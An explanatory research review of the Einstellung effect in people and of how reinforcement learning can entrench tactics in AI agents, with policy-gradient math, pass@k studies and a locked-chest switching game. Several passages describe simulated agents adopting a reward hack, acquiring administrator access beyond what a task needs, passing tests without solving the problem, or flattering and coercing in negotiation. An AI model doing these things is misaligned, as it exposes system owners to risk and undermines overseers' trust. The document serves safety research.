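# Strategy entrenchment in reinforcement-trained AI agents and its bearing on power-seeking

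## The water-jar experiment and the meaning of strategy entrenchment

Strategy entrenchment is the continued use of a previously rewarded tactic when a simpler or better one is available. Psychologists call the human form the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a setting or an attitude. People who show it apply a method they have practised to a new problem that has an easier solution. Reinforcement learning, which makes an AI agent's behaviour more likely when it earns a reward, might similarly lock in whichever tactic first earned one. It might instead teach the agent to follow the evidence in front of it, or it might reduce a network's capacity to learn anything new. Which of these happens matters for AI safety, because some tactics that earn rewards across many tasks, such as obtaining broad access to a computer system, also give an agent more power than a particular task needs.

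### Luchins's experiment

The standard demonstration in people is a set of arithmetic puzzles about water jars, which the psychologist Abraham Luchins published in 1942. A participant has three unmarked jars, A, B and C, and has to measure out a stated amount. In the first practice problem, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice: 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. The same recipe, B − A − 2C, also solves the next four practice problems.

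Participants then get two critical problems, which can be solved by both the practised method and a simpler one. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, the practised method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does filling A and pouring off C (23 − 3 = 20). Next is an extinction problem, on which the practised method fails and another works. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the practised method gives 42, while A − C gives 25. The series ends with two more critical problems, to check whether the habit comes back. Participants had two and a half minutes for each problem.

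Luchins and Luchins (1996), in *Einstellungs-Effekte*, reprinted the 1942 figures for 79 Brooklyn College students who had all used the recipe on the last two practice problems. On the first two critical problems, 82% of their answers used the long recipe and 17% used the short method. On the extinction problem, 56% of the students failed. Seeing the recipe fail there did not break the habit in the rest either, and 64% of answers to the final critical problems used it again.

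Those numbers need a comparison group, since people overlook easy answers for many reasons. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) cites one from the Luchinses' 1959 book, in which 64% of the practised participants failed the extinction problem, against 5% of a control group that had skipped the practice problems. The 56% figure comes from a different report. The control group started with the critical problems, so its members had two chances to use the short method before they needed it. The gap therefore probably overstates the effect of practice a little, though the effect is still very large for five short sums.

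Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022) reports that more than half of the practised participants found the short method after Luchins warned them "Don't be blind". So many of them had been able to find it but missed it because they had no reason to look. Luchins accepted that habits are useful, but he worried about cases where "the habit masters the individual".

### What strengthens and weakens the effect

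Luchins believed that practice beyond the first problem made no difference, but he never published a systematic test. Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested this in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*. They randomly assigned 81 undergraduates to 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems, then gave everyone the same five problems: two critical problems, the extinction problem and two more critical problems. The figures below are percentages of the participants in each group.

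| Practice problems | Short method on both early critical problems | Failed the extinction problem | Short method on both late critical problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 5 | 95 |
| 1 | 22 | 11 | 89 |
| 5 | 27 | 0 | 73 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 20 | 12 | 25 | 38 |
| 40 | 7 | 57 | 29 |

A single practice problem cut use of the short method from 76% to 22%. Failure on the extinction problem appeared only after much more practice. Everyone with 5 or 10 practice problems solved it, while 57% of those with 40 did not. The groups averaged only 13 or 14 people, so no single group's result is very reliable, but the overall decline with practice is clear.

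The two kinds of test problem therefore measure different things. After ten practice problems, people who use the long recipe on a critical problem can evidently still find the short method when nothing else works. After forty, many people cannot, or at least do not. An experimenter who reports only critical problems will see "rigidity" almost at once, but won't know whether people could still find the short method when they needed it.

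Some theories of skill predict that people start noticing alternatives again once a method becomes fully automatic, because it frees their attention. Crooks and McNeil found no sign of this rebound with up to forty problems.

The strength of the effect also varies with who takes the test and under what conditions. When Luchins and Luchins gave the problems to students in the 1990s, the effect was weaker than in 1942. The fairest comparison uses the 54 newer students who had also used the recipe on both of the last practice problems. They used it in 56% of their answers on the first critical problems, against 82% in 1942, and 14% of them failed the extinction problem, against 56%. Luchins and Luchins suggested that more of the new students were studying technical subjects, that schools drilled pupils less, and that some students might have read about the experiment. Time pressure seemed to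 matter too. Among 18 students who worked on paper with the full two and a half minutes, 6% failed the extinction problem, compared with 22% of 18 military cadets who had only 100 seconds. But the cadets came from a different institution, so time pressure may not explain all of that difference. There is therefore no fixed human rate for judging whether an AI system is more or less rigid than people.

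Handling real jars also weakens the habit. In two experiments reported in *Einstellung defused* (Vallée-Tourangeau, Euden and Hearn, 2011), participants who solved the problems with water at a sink persisted significantly less with the long recipe than those who worked on paper. The Luchinses had little success with real jars and fluid in 1950, so the equipment alone may not explain the effect.

### Chess players who looked and did not see

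Five practice sums don't make someone an expert, so Bilalić and colleagues studied the effect of years of practice by giving strong chess players a position with two forced wins. One was the "smothered mate", a five-move sequence with a queen sacrifice that every serious player learns young. The other was less familiar and took three moves. They told the players to find the shortest win and set no time limit. Players who missed it then saw the same position with one piece moved, so that only the three-move win remained. The first position is therefore a critical problem and the second an extinction problem.

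All six grandmasters found the short win in the first position, as did half of the international masters and two of the eleven masters. None of the eleven candidate masters found it. When the familiar mate was removed, every player who had missed the short win found it. Bilalić and colleagues measured the size of the effect by also giving the second position to weaker players who had never seen the first. The presence of the familiar solution lowered strong players' performance to that of players about three standard deviations below them, a gap at which the weaker player almost never wins a game.

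More practice made the students in the jar experiment less flexible, but the most practised chess players were the most flexible. The difference probably lies in what they practised. The students repeated one recipe, while grandmasters have met an enormous variety of positions, including many where the unfamiliar pattern wins. Bilalić and colleagues propose that the grandmasters had stored that pattern well enough for it to come to mind in the few seconds they spent checking. Their paper also describes an older chess experiment by Pertti Saariluoma that fits this explanation. After practising the smothered mate, ten of his twelve players missed two shorter wins. He then drilled half of the players in one of the shorter wins and half in the other. This narrow retraining gave each group a new habit, so it used the win it had just practised and missed the other.

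The players who failed all said they were looking for a shorter solution, and they searched for about as long as the players who succeeded, roughly eight to ten seconds. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, recorded players' eye movements and found that those who reported looking for a better solution kept looking at the squares that mattered for the one they already had. Their later review, *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, reports that the interference continued in a second position, where the familiar mate was no longer possible. Players who had first seen the position with both wins needed 78 seconds to find the shorter one in the second position, while comparable players who saw only the second position needed 37.

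This blindness has a limit. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, gave players problems in which the familiar move was either good but not the best, or a blunder. When it was a blunder, all of the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and they gradually looked away from it. Players noticed that the familiar move was a blunder far more readily than they noticed that a better move was available.

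### When reusing a method is the sensible choice

Binz and Schulz (2022) argue in *Reconstructing the Einstellung Effect* that sticking with the long recipe is less of a mistake than it has looked so far. They reconstructed the data from Luchins's conditions, including the warnings, the time pressure and the different numbers and orders of tasks, and showed that one model of resource-rational decision-making reproduces all of the effects. A resource-rational strategy makes the best use of limited time and thought. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) defines a strategy's resource-rationality as its expected benefit minus the cost of using it. On that definition, a method that gives worse answers can still be the right one to use if it takes little enough time and thought.

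In Binz and Schulz's model, a person comes to a problem with a prior preference among methods, formed by experience, and adjusts it towards the methods that pay best, as far as time allows. A common way to write such a rule is

p(a) ∝ p₀(a) · exp(β · U(a))

Here p₀(a) is the prior probability of choosing method a, U(a) is how good the method is on the present problem, and β is the time and effort available. When β is zero, people act on the prior alone, and as β grows they come to choose the best method whatever the prior was. *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (2016) tested a rule of this kind on people solving puzzles under time limits. Their choices moved closer to the prior when they had less time, and a version of the rule without a prior fitted the data significantly worse.

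Suppose, for illustration, that practice has left a student with a 95% leaning towards the long recipe and 5% towards the short method, and that the short method is better by one unit. The student picks the short method about 13% of the time when β is 1, 51% when β is 3, and 89% when β is 5. On an extinction problem, only the short method works, so suppose it is better by five units instead of one. The student then picks it 89% of the time even when β is 1. Crooks and McNeil found roughly this pattern after five or ten practice problems, with hardly anyone using the short method until the recipe failed, when everyone found it.

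This account can be abused, because a strong enough prior will fit almost any amount of stubbornness. A good fit therefore does not by itself show that the stubbornness was sensible. The prior must also have been reasonable given what the person had seen. In Luchins's design it mostly was. After solving five problems with one recipe, a participant who expects it to solve the sixth is correct.

The chess results are harder to explain this way. Those players had unlimited time and were explicitly asked for the shortest win, yet they stopped after about nine seconds. Even if they stopped because they thought further search would be a waste, players were poor judges of this. Bilalić and colleagues showed both wins to twelve other experts, who guessed that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one. The true figures were 18% and zero. A master who expects a short win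 to be easy to see will take a few fruitless seconds as good evidence that there isn't one. The eye movements also suggest that the familiar solution makes the search itself less productive, and so is part of the reason that finding a shorter win takes effort.

Even so, the account supplies a standard that a bare count of long solutions lacks. Looking for a better method is worthwhile when

p × n × s > c

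where p is the chance that the search turns up a better method, n is the number of problems still to come, s is the saving on each of them, and c is the cost of the search. Take someone who would need 20 seconds to search, has an even chance of success, and would save 5 seconds a problem. With four problems left the expected saving is 10 seconds, and keeping the recipe is the right decision. With forty left it is 100 seconds, and the same person ought to look. Reuse is a fault only if the expected saving exceeds the cost of looking. An AI agent that takes a long route to a correct answer has not yet shown a defect, and anyone who wants to call it one has to put some price on the search, in computing time or in the risk of breaking something that works.

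### From people to trained models

Applying these ideas to AI requires some terms. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights until the network predicts huge amounts of existing text well. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it to imitate sample answers. In preference training, people compare answers, the developer trains a second network (the reward model) to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out, this optimisation relies only on the reward model, so anything people care about that the reward model misses has no influence on the training.

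The most important training stage here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a piece of code that has to pass tests. The model makes many attempts, the program scores them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The reward is the score, a number that the training procedure uses to change the model's weights. A policy is the rule, held in those weights, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The base model is the language model before reinforcement learning. An agent is a model that repeatedly issues a command, such as one to open a file or run a program, and uses the result to choose its next command.

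Developers often add a penalty to reinforcement learning for moving too far from the starting model. The ideal policy under such a penalty has the same form as the equation for the student with the jars, with the starting model in place of the prior. In Binz and Schulz's model, however, people trade off habit against benefit afresh on each problem. For a trained agent, much of that trade-off was made during training, and the result is already stored in the weights when the agent meets a new task.

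This is why "the agent used the long method" can describe different conditions. The agent may not have looked for a simpler method. In that case, its policy still gives the short method a fair probability, and the agent will use it if given a hint or asked to check for alternatives. Most of the human evidence is of this kind, as the success of "Don't be blind" suggests.

Training may also have taught the agent never to try the short method. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model based on what it does during training, so a method it has stopped trying can no longer earn a reward. To detect this, an experimenter can sample the trained model and the base model many times on the same problem. If the base model sometimes uses the short method and the trained model never does, training has suppressed it. The closest human parallel is the group given forty practice problems, more than half of whom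 failed to produce A − C even when nothing else would work.

Or the network may be unable to learn the short method. In that case, its behaviour would barely change when the developer demonstrated and rewarded the method, though a fresh network of the same design would learn it easily. Plasticity loss, a decline over training in a network's ability to learn from new data, would look like this. Primacy bias, a tendency to overfit the earliest experience, would produce some of the same signs. The jar and chess studies offer no human example of this inability. The chess players who had missed the short win found it as soon as the familiar one was gone.

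A prompt may help an agent that has not looked for another method, but it will do little if the agent's network cannot learn. The experiment's designers cannot tell which remedy to try if they record only which method the agent used.

The tactics that raise safety concerns are those that give an agent excess power, meaning access, resources or control beyond the minimum needed to do the task equally well. If an agent obtains administrator rights to read a file that an ordinary account could open just as easily, it has excess power, whatever led it to obtain those rights.

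Such a task has the structure of a critical problem, since both the broad rights and the narrow ones are enough to complete it. But the habit is harder to justify here than with the jars. A student who pours more water than necessary wastes only their own time, while needless administrator rights mostly put the system's owner at risk. Unless the developer has built that risk into the reward, training ignores it and counts only the effort saved. A habit of taking broad access can therefore look efficient in training and still leave the owner worse off than if the agent had searched for the narrower route.

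## The view that reinforcement locks in whatever paid first

Training can stop an agent from trying a short method that its network could still carry out, even when neither the reward nor the network is flawed. A method becomes more probable when the agent tries it and gets more than the average reward, so most of the gains go to the methods the agent already tries most often. A worse method can therefore become more common than a better one early in training, and the better one may become too rare to recover before training ends.

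### Why common tactics grow faster

Policy gradient methods are the family of training rules that raise the probability of actions in proportion to how far they beat the average reward. In the simplest case, an agent chooses among a few tactics for one task. Each tactic i has an adjustable score θᵢ, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

πᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)

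If tactic i earns reward rᵢ, the average reward is R = Σⱼ πⱼrⱼ, and training moves each logit in the direction that increases R. A small rise in θᵢ increases πᵢ at the rate πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) and reduces every other πⱼ at the rate πᵢπⱼ. Adding up the effects on reward gives

∂R/∂θᵢ = πᵢrᵢ − πᵢ Σⱼ πⱼrⱼ = πᵢ(rᵢ − R)

The term in brackets is the tactic's advantage, the amount by which it beats the average. So each tactic's logit changes by the product of the tactic's probability, its advantage, and a step size that is the same for all tactics.

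Suppose an agent has an elaborate tactic that works 90% of the time and a simple one that always works but that it rarely tries.

| Tactic | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Logit update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaborate | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Simple | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.0054 |
| Failure | 0.49 | 0 | −0.46 | −0.2254 |

The average reward is 0.46. The simple tactic earns more, but the elaborate tactic's logit rises about forty times as fast, because the simple tactic is fifty times rarer and its advantage is only 1.23 times as large.

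If two tactics earn the same reward, which one training favors depends only on how often the agent uses each. Both have the same advantage A, so the gap between their logits changes at the rate (π₁ − π₂)A, where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities of using each tactic. A is positive as long as the agent still sometimes does something that earns less, so the tactic that starts out more likely gains a larger lead.

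### Simulations with three actions

Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, simulated these updates in 2026 for a policy with three actions. In one set of runs, two of the actions earned the same reward and the third earned less. With exact updates, computed from the true probabilities, whichever of the two better actions was more likely at the start came to dominate. Real training estimates the update from a limited number of attempts. When Geodesic did the same and gave the two better actions equal starting probabilities, different runs came to favour different actions, depending on which one the agent happened to try in the first few steps. Runs with small batches and large steps diverged more.

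Geodesic also tried unequal rewards. An honest attempt at the task earned 0.8 on average, because the imagined model could solve only 80% of the tasks, while a hack that bypassed the task earned 1.0. When both approaches started out equally likely, exact updates led to the hack. If the hack started out rare enough, the policy learned the honest approach first and turned to the hack only after much more training. With sampled updates, the same starting probabilities could lead to either approach. Even starts that were safe under exact updates sometimes ended in hacking, because the agent happened to try the hack early. Lock-in would help the developer here because it would preserve the honest approach.

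The late switch to the hack also shows that lock-in need not be permanent. In this model, exact updates always reach the best-rewarded action eventually if the steps are small enough. Geodesic credits the proof to Barzdukas and colleagues (2026).

"Eventually" can be a long time, though. In the example above, the elaborate tactic scores above the average as long as attempts that use neither tactic keep the average below 0.9. With exact updates in very small steps, the simple tactic's probability drops from 1% to about 0.03% before it starts to recover, and by then fewer than one attempt in ten thousand uses neither tactic. A developer watching the success rate would probably have stopped the run long before that.

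### How a rare tactic disappears

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, samples a group of attempts at each problem and compares each attempt with the group's average. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculated that if a tactic has a 1% chance of appearing in any one attempt, a group of eight attempts will miss it 92.3% of the time. At 0.03%, the lowest probability in Zhou's example, the group will miss it 99.8% of the time.

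If none of the eight attempts in a group uses the simple tactic, the group's update can't reinforce it. If some attempts succeed with the elaborate tactic and others fail, the elaborate tactic becomes more likely. If all eight succeed with it, every attempt's reward equals the average, so the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Sampled updates match the exact ones on average, because the simple tactic is strongly reinforced on the rare occasions when it appears. But a single run may end before that happens often enough, and updates from other problems can make the tactic even rarer, since all problems share the same weights.

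Sampling does little harm when the best option is already common. In *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Barke (2026) ran 256 training runs at each of several batch sizes, using a small simulated agent that initially gave the best answers about 60% of the time. Every run reached an average reward of at least 0.9. They then drew the attempts from a different distribution, in which the best answers had a probability of about 0.00003, and corrected for the change so that the average update stayed the same. With 16 attempts per update, more than 80% of the runs fell short of 0.9, and with 256 attempts, 5.5% still did. Failure to sample the best answers doesn't explain all of these shortfalls, because the correction also makes training jump abruptly whenever a rare answer appears.

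### Evidence from language models

A language model has far more than three actions, and its tactics share weights, so the simple rule might not carry over. The best evidence that some of it does comes from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a large model whose weights are public. Reflection AI used a formula of the same kind to predict how behaviours would change during reinforcement learning, based on how common each behaviour was beforehand and how much better it scored than the alternatives. One constant was fitted on a single completed run and reused for the others. Across 318 runs, a version of the formula for reward predicted the gains with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler predictor, how often the starting model succeeded at least once in several attempts. The formula for behaviours also predicted whether training would amplify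 or suppress particular bad habits under different rewards.

Reflection AI's formula predicts that habits with no effect on the reward stay as common as they were, while in Geodesic's simulations the more common of two equally good tactics takes over. The formula compares attempts that show a habit with all attempts that don't, including failures. A habit that appears equally often in successes and failures, such as a style of formatting, therefore has no advantage and should stay as common as it was. Geodesic's tactics, by contrast, are separate ways to succeed, so each has an advantage over failing. Taking broad access could be either kind of habit, depending on whether the agent does it on every attempt or as part of one method that works.

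Reflection AI also wanted its model to admit ignorance, but the model declined to answer questions so rarely that reinforcement learning had almost nothing to reward. The researchers first trained it on examples, 66% of which were refusals to guess, and then rewarded it for declining when it didn't know.

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, observed tactics competing directly. They pretrained small models from scratch on mathematical text that included solutions in three recognisable formats: two styles of code (TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1) and ordinary prose. They then trained the models on arithmetic word problems with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers. In a model with 150 million weights, the TinyGSM format became dominant within the first pass through the problems, which was also when accuracy rose most. Towards the end of training, the model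 solved slightly fewer problems than it had earlier when given 64 attempts at each.

The model usually settled on the format in which it was most accurate at the start. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in TinyGSM style, but switched to TinyGSM during training. By the simple rule, TinyGSM would need an advantage more than 2.2 times as large to grow faster from the first update. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 text in pretraining. The starting shares were similar and TinyGSM was still more accurate, but this time the model settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and its overall accuracy fell. They call this a failure mode, and it is the clearest case in their work of training locking in the worse tactic.

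A larger model, with a billion weights, fits neither pattern. It moved to prose, its rarest format at the start, even though TinyGSM was more accurate at the time. The simple rule can't produce this, because it assumes each tactic's reward is fixed. A real network gets better at a format as it trains on it, and the larger model probably had more room to improve in prose.

Kim and Barke found a similar narrowing on hard problems. They trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 500 mathematics problems that it solved about 2% of the time, and tested it on 300 others. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model improved faster at first than versions trained with hints, but fell behind after about 250 of the 500 updates. Given many attempts at each test problem, it solved fewer problems than it had before training. Kim and Barke attribute this to training that repeatedly reinforced a few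 early successes. Both versions trained with hints learned from the successes of a copy of the model that had seen part of the solution, and both solved more problems than the model had before training.

Hints can also entrench a tactic. In one of Kim and Barke's simulations, the helper was biased toward answers worth half the reward. Training that didn't correct for that bias got stuck at a reward of 0.5, while ordinary training went on to find the full-reward answers.

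### Whether training removes solutions or adds them

Researchers usually measure this narrowing with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt is p, its chance of solving it in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model can improve at low k while getting worse at high k. Suppose it solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises one to 90% and lowers the other to zero. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, while its pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes the drop at high k to this kind of polarisation.

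*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of up to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. In one run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly everything the trained model could. The paper concluded that reinforcement learning made the model better at finding solutions it already had, without adding new ones.

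Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models had succeeded through lucky guesses, since a model with enough attempts can reach the right number by bad reasoning. They read the answers to the hardest arithmetic problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also made the trained model's output as random as the base model's. It still solved fewer problems than the base model at high k, so less varied wording alone doesn't explain the gap.

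Several papers in 2026 disputed the claim that training adds nothing. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Suqin Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. During training, the model began to solve some of them, including some from a benchmark outside the training data, though losses elsewhere increasingly cancelled the gains. This doesn't prove that the solutions were entirely new, because a model with a 0.2% chance of success will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. But going from almost never solving a problem to sometimes solving it still matters to anyone using the model.

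The effect of reinforcement learning may also depend on the checkpoint it starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues trained a model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning at different stages. Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. When they applied it directly to pretraining checkpoints, pass@32 consistently rose. This result doesn't show what happens at several hundred attempts, where some of the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments overtook their reinforcement-trained versions.

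Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that longer training on varied problems keeps the trained model ahead of the base model. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) includes a theorem that reconciles this with the findings of Yue and colleagues. If training makes the model worse at hard enough problems, the base model must overtake it at some number of attempts k. Otherwise, the base model doesn't overtake it. Whether reinforcement learning narrows a model therefore depends on which problems the model gets worse at.

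Zhou found those losses among problems that the base model rarely solves. He trained a model with 7 billion weights on olympiad-level mathematics. Pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 barely moved, from 69.1% to 68.3%. On a separate set of 3,000 problems, the model lost an average of 654 of these rarely solved ones after training. The exact number is doubtful because another table in the paper gives only 201 losses across all problems.

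A simple change to training prevented most of the damage. Zhou stopped rewarding answers to problems that the base model had failed in all eight trial attempts, and penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour on those problems. Pass@256 rose to 73.0%, and pass@1 also ended higher, at 29.0%. Applying the penalty to every problem works less reliably. Zhao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty preserved some of the losing formats and kept pass@64 stable, while Yue and colleagues found that a small penalty made pass@128 much worse.

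Pass@k is an indirect measure of entrenchment, because it counts the problems a model solves regardless of how it solves them. A model that dropped every short solution but kept a long one for each problem would get the same score. The score can also fall without entrenchment, if a model loses its only way of solving a problem but does not come to favor any tactic. The work on formats gives more direct evidence, though a format is only a rough proxy for a method.

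### When favouring the familiar has a cost

A natural objection is that lock-in between equally good tactics does no harm, because the developer gets the same result from any tactic that earns the full reward. Overman and Bayati (2026) give this some mathematical support in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*. They studied a learner that repeatedly chooses among many options with unknown rewards, favouring whichever has done best so far without deliberately exploring. When nearly optimal options are plentiful, its average loss per choice shrinks towards zero over time, so it loses little by settling early.

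But "equally good" here means equal in reward, and rewards leave things out. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* gives the example of code that merely passes the tests earning the same score as code that solves the problem properly. In a simulated negotiation, collaboration, flattery and subtle coercion might all close a deal on similar terms. It is also easy to leave an agent's effort, its side effects and the access it takes out of the reward.

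Suppose an agent completes a task with broad access in 30% of its attempts and with narrow access in 10%, and fails in the other 60%. Both routes earn a reward of 1. Under exact updates, by the time failures have fallen to 1%, the agent uses broad access in about 95% of attempts and narrow access in 4%. Use of the narrow route has fallen by more than half, even though it earned full reward every time. This leaves the system's owner worse off, because the owner bears the risk of broad access.

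The same thing can happen to the reasons behind an agent's behaviour. In another simulation, Geodesic gave an agent two sets of motives, one aligned with its developer's wishes and one not. Both sets led to the same behaviour in training, and whichever was more common at the start took over. The runs looked the same until the agents faced new situations, where they behaved differently.

A developer who notices the omission can add a penalty for access, but a small penalty may not help soon enough. If the penalty for broad access is 0.05 of the reward in the example above, the logit for broad access still rises almost three times as fast as that for narrow access at the first update. The penalty would have to exceed half of the reward for the narrow route to grow faster from the start. It may be easier to change the starting point, as Reflection AI did when it taught its model to decline questions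 before rewarding it for doing so. If demonstrations first made the two routes equally common, any penalty, however small, would favour the narrow one from the first update.

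## The view that reinforcement makes agents follow the evidence

An agent that drops its usual tactic when that tactic fails, and then succeeds with another, is rewarded for switching, and training makes it more likely to switch next time. On this view, reinforcement weakens a habit wherever the evidence goes against it. The same update rule also lets a common tactic crowd out a rare one, so the disagreement is about when an agent gets enough reward for switching to learn to do it.

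Ordinary language models are poor subjects for this question because nobody knows exactly how strongly pretraining has inclined them towards a familiar action, or what the right response is when the evidence is ambiguous. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by training small models from scratch on games they had generated.

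### The locked-chest game

In the game, one to three obstacles, such as a locked chest, block the exit from a room. Each obstacle has two tools next to it, for example a key and a hammer, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if it gets out within a step limit. The key opens a normal chest 80% of the time, and the hammer never does. A few chests have a changed lock that only the hammer opens, and it works every time. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so a failed key could mean bad luck or a changed lock. The game therefore tests set-shifting, which means switching to a new rule or tool after the old one stops working without any signal.

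If a share ν of the locks has changed, Bayes' rule gives the probability that this one has, after k failures of the key:

b(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) · 0.2ᵏ)

Here 0.2 is the chance that the key fails on a normal lock. When one attempt remains, the hammer works with probability b and the key with probability 0.8(1 − b), so the hammer is the better choice once b exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. The table shows the case where 5% of locks change.

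| Failures of the key | Belief that the lock has changed (also the hammer's chance of winning) | Key's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 76% |
| 1 | 21% | 63% |
| 2 | 57% | 35% |
| 3 | 87% | 11% |

An ideal agent tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer. If 30% of locks change, the agent's belief that the lock has changed reaches 68% after one failure, and the agent should switch then.

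Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained their models on 9 million games played by a script they wrote, which switched to the hammer with probability b(k). After two failures, the script used the hammer 57% of the time, although it would have won more often by always using it. The models copied this hedging almost exactly, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two.

### What reinforcement changed

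They then trained the models with GRPO, which compares each attempt with the average of its group. Each run had 200 updates of 512 attempts each. The step limit was tight enough that the choice an agent made after a few failures was often its last.

After training, the agent was more likely to make the better choice, whether that was to switch or to persist. One might have expected it to become more stubborn, because the key opens most chests and so most of the rewarded attempts use the key. The probability of switching fell from 22% to 10% after one failure but rose from 56% to 77% after two. For locks that change 30% of the time, it rose from 67% to 84% after one failure. On new problems, reinforcement learning closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the base model and the best possible policy.

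The update rule explains why the key's general success didn't determine the outcome. When an agent has only two options, A and D, the gap between their logits changes at the rate 2·p(A)·p(D)·(r(A) − r(D)), where p is the probability of choosing an option and r is that option's expected reward. Exact updates therefore always favour the better option, however rare it is. In the earlier examples, a worse tactic could pull ahead only because failure was a third option.

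The rate of learning still depends on how often the agent tries each option. When it picks the hammer 56% of the time, the product p(A)·p(D) is about 0.25. When it picks the hammer 1 time in 232, the product is about 0.004, so learning starts almost sixty times more slowly.

### When switching is too rare to learn

To see what happens in that range, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues mixed in games by a second scripted player, which kept trying the key until it had failed four times. By changing the mix, they varied how often the training games showed a switch after two failures, from 1 in 23 decisions down to 1 in 23,000. They did 210 training runs across seven frequencies.

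When the games showed the switch most often, 21 of 30 runs learned to switch. When the games showed it in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of the 90 runs did. Reinforcement learning even reduced the small probability that the base model had given the switch, by between a quarter and a half. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues attribute this to the rewards that the key keeps earning. Since the hammer is the better choice after two failures, the pressure against switching presumably comes from the many situations in which the key is right, and carries over through the shared weights.

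Sharing weights also worked in the other direction. The game had nine test rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. In 138 of the 210 runs, the agent didn't learn to switch tools on any of the rules. In 53 it learned to switch on all nine, and in the other 19 on some of them. In one run, the agent never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The successful agents had evidently learned something general, like "if the usual tool fails, try the other one". Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suspect that all the rules rely on one mechanism in the network, but they have not looked for it.

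### Counting successful groups

The expected number of successful groups separates the runs that learned from those that didn't, and an experimenter can calculate it before training. A group is successful if at least one attempt wins with the hammer, and only successful groups can reinforce the hammer. If each of a group's N attempts has probability q of winning with the hammer, the group succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, as with pass@k. Adding up these probabilities over every group in the run gives the expected number.

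Across 400 runs, the agent had an even chance of learning to switch when the expected number of successful groups was about 35. It learned to switch in about one run in ten when that number was 10, and in about nine in ten when it was 80.

The number of attempts predicts the outcome much less well. At the highest switch frequency, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch when the researchers divided 102,400 attempts into groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. A run with groups of 256 covers 400 chests. About 20 of those have changed locks, so using the hammer can earn a reward in only about 20 groups, however many attempts each contains. When the researchers presented the same 400 chests eight times each, all 10 runs learned to switch.

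The count also explains the 90 failures. The switch occurred at a rate of 1 in 232, so the standard budget provided too few successful groups. With four to eight times that budget, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. If the switch were ten times rarer, half of the runs should learn it with about 40 times the standard budget.

The threshold depends on the training settings. Lower learning rates required two to three times as many successful groups, and a strong penalty for moving away from the base model required about one and a half times as many. Model size made no detectable difference, though the largest model had only 85 million weights.

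These results largely reconcile the two views. In the same game, the same algorithm makes an agent responsive if switching succeeds often enough during training, and more stubborn otherwise. Near the threshold, the outcome depends mostly on chance, so the same base model could learn to switch in one run and fail to in another. A developer who trains a single agent and finds it stubborn has therefore learned little about whether reinforcement learning makes agents stubborn.

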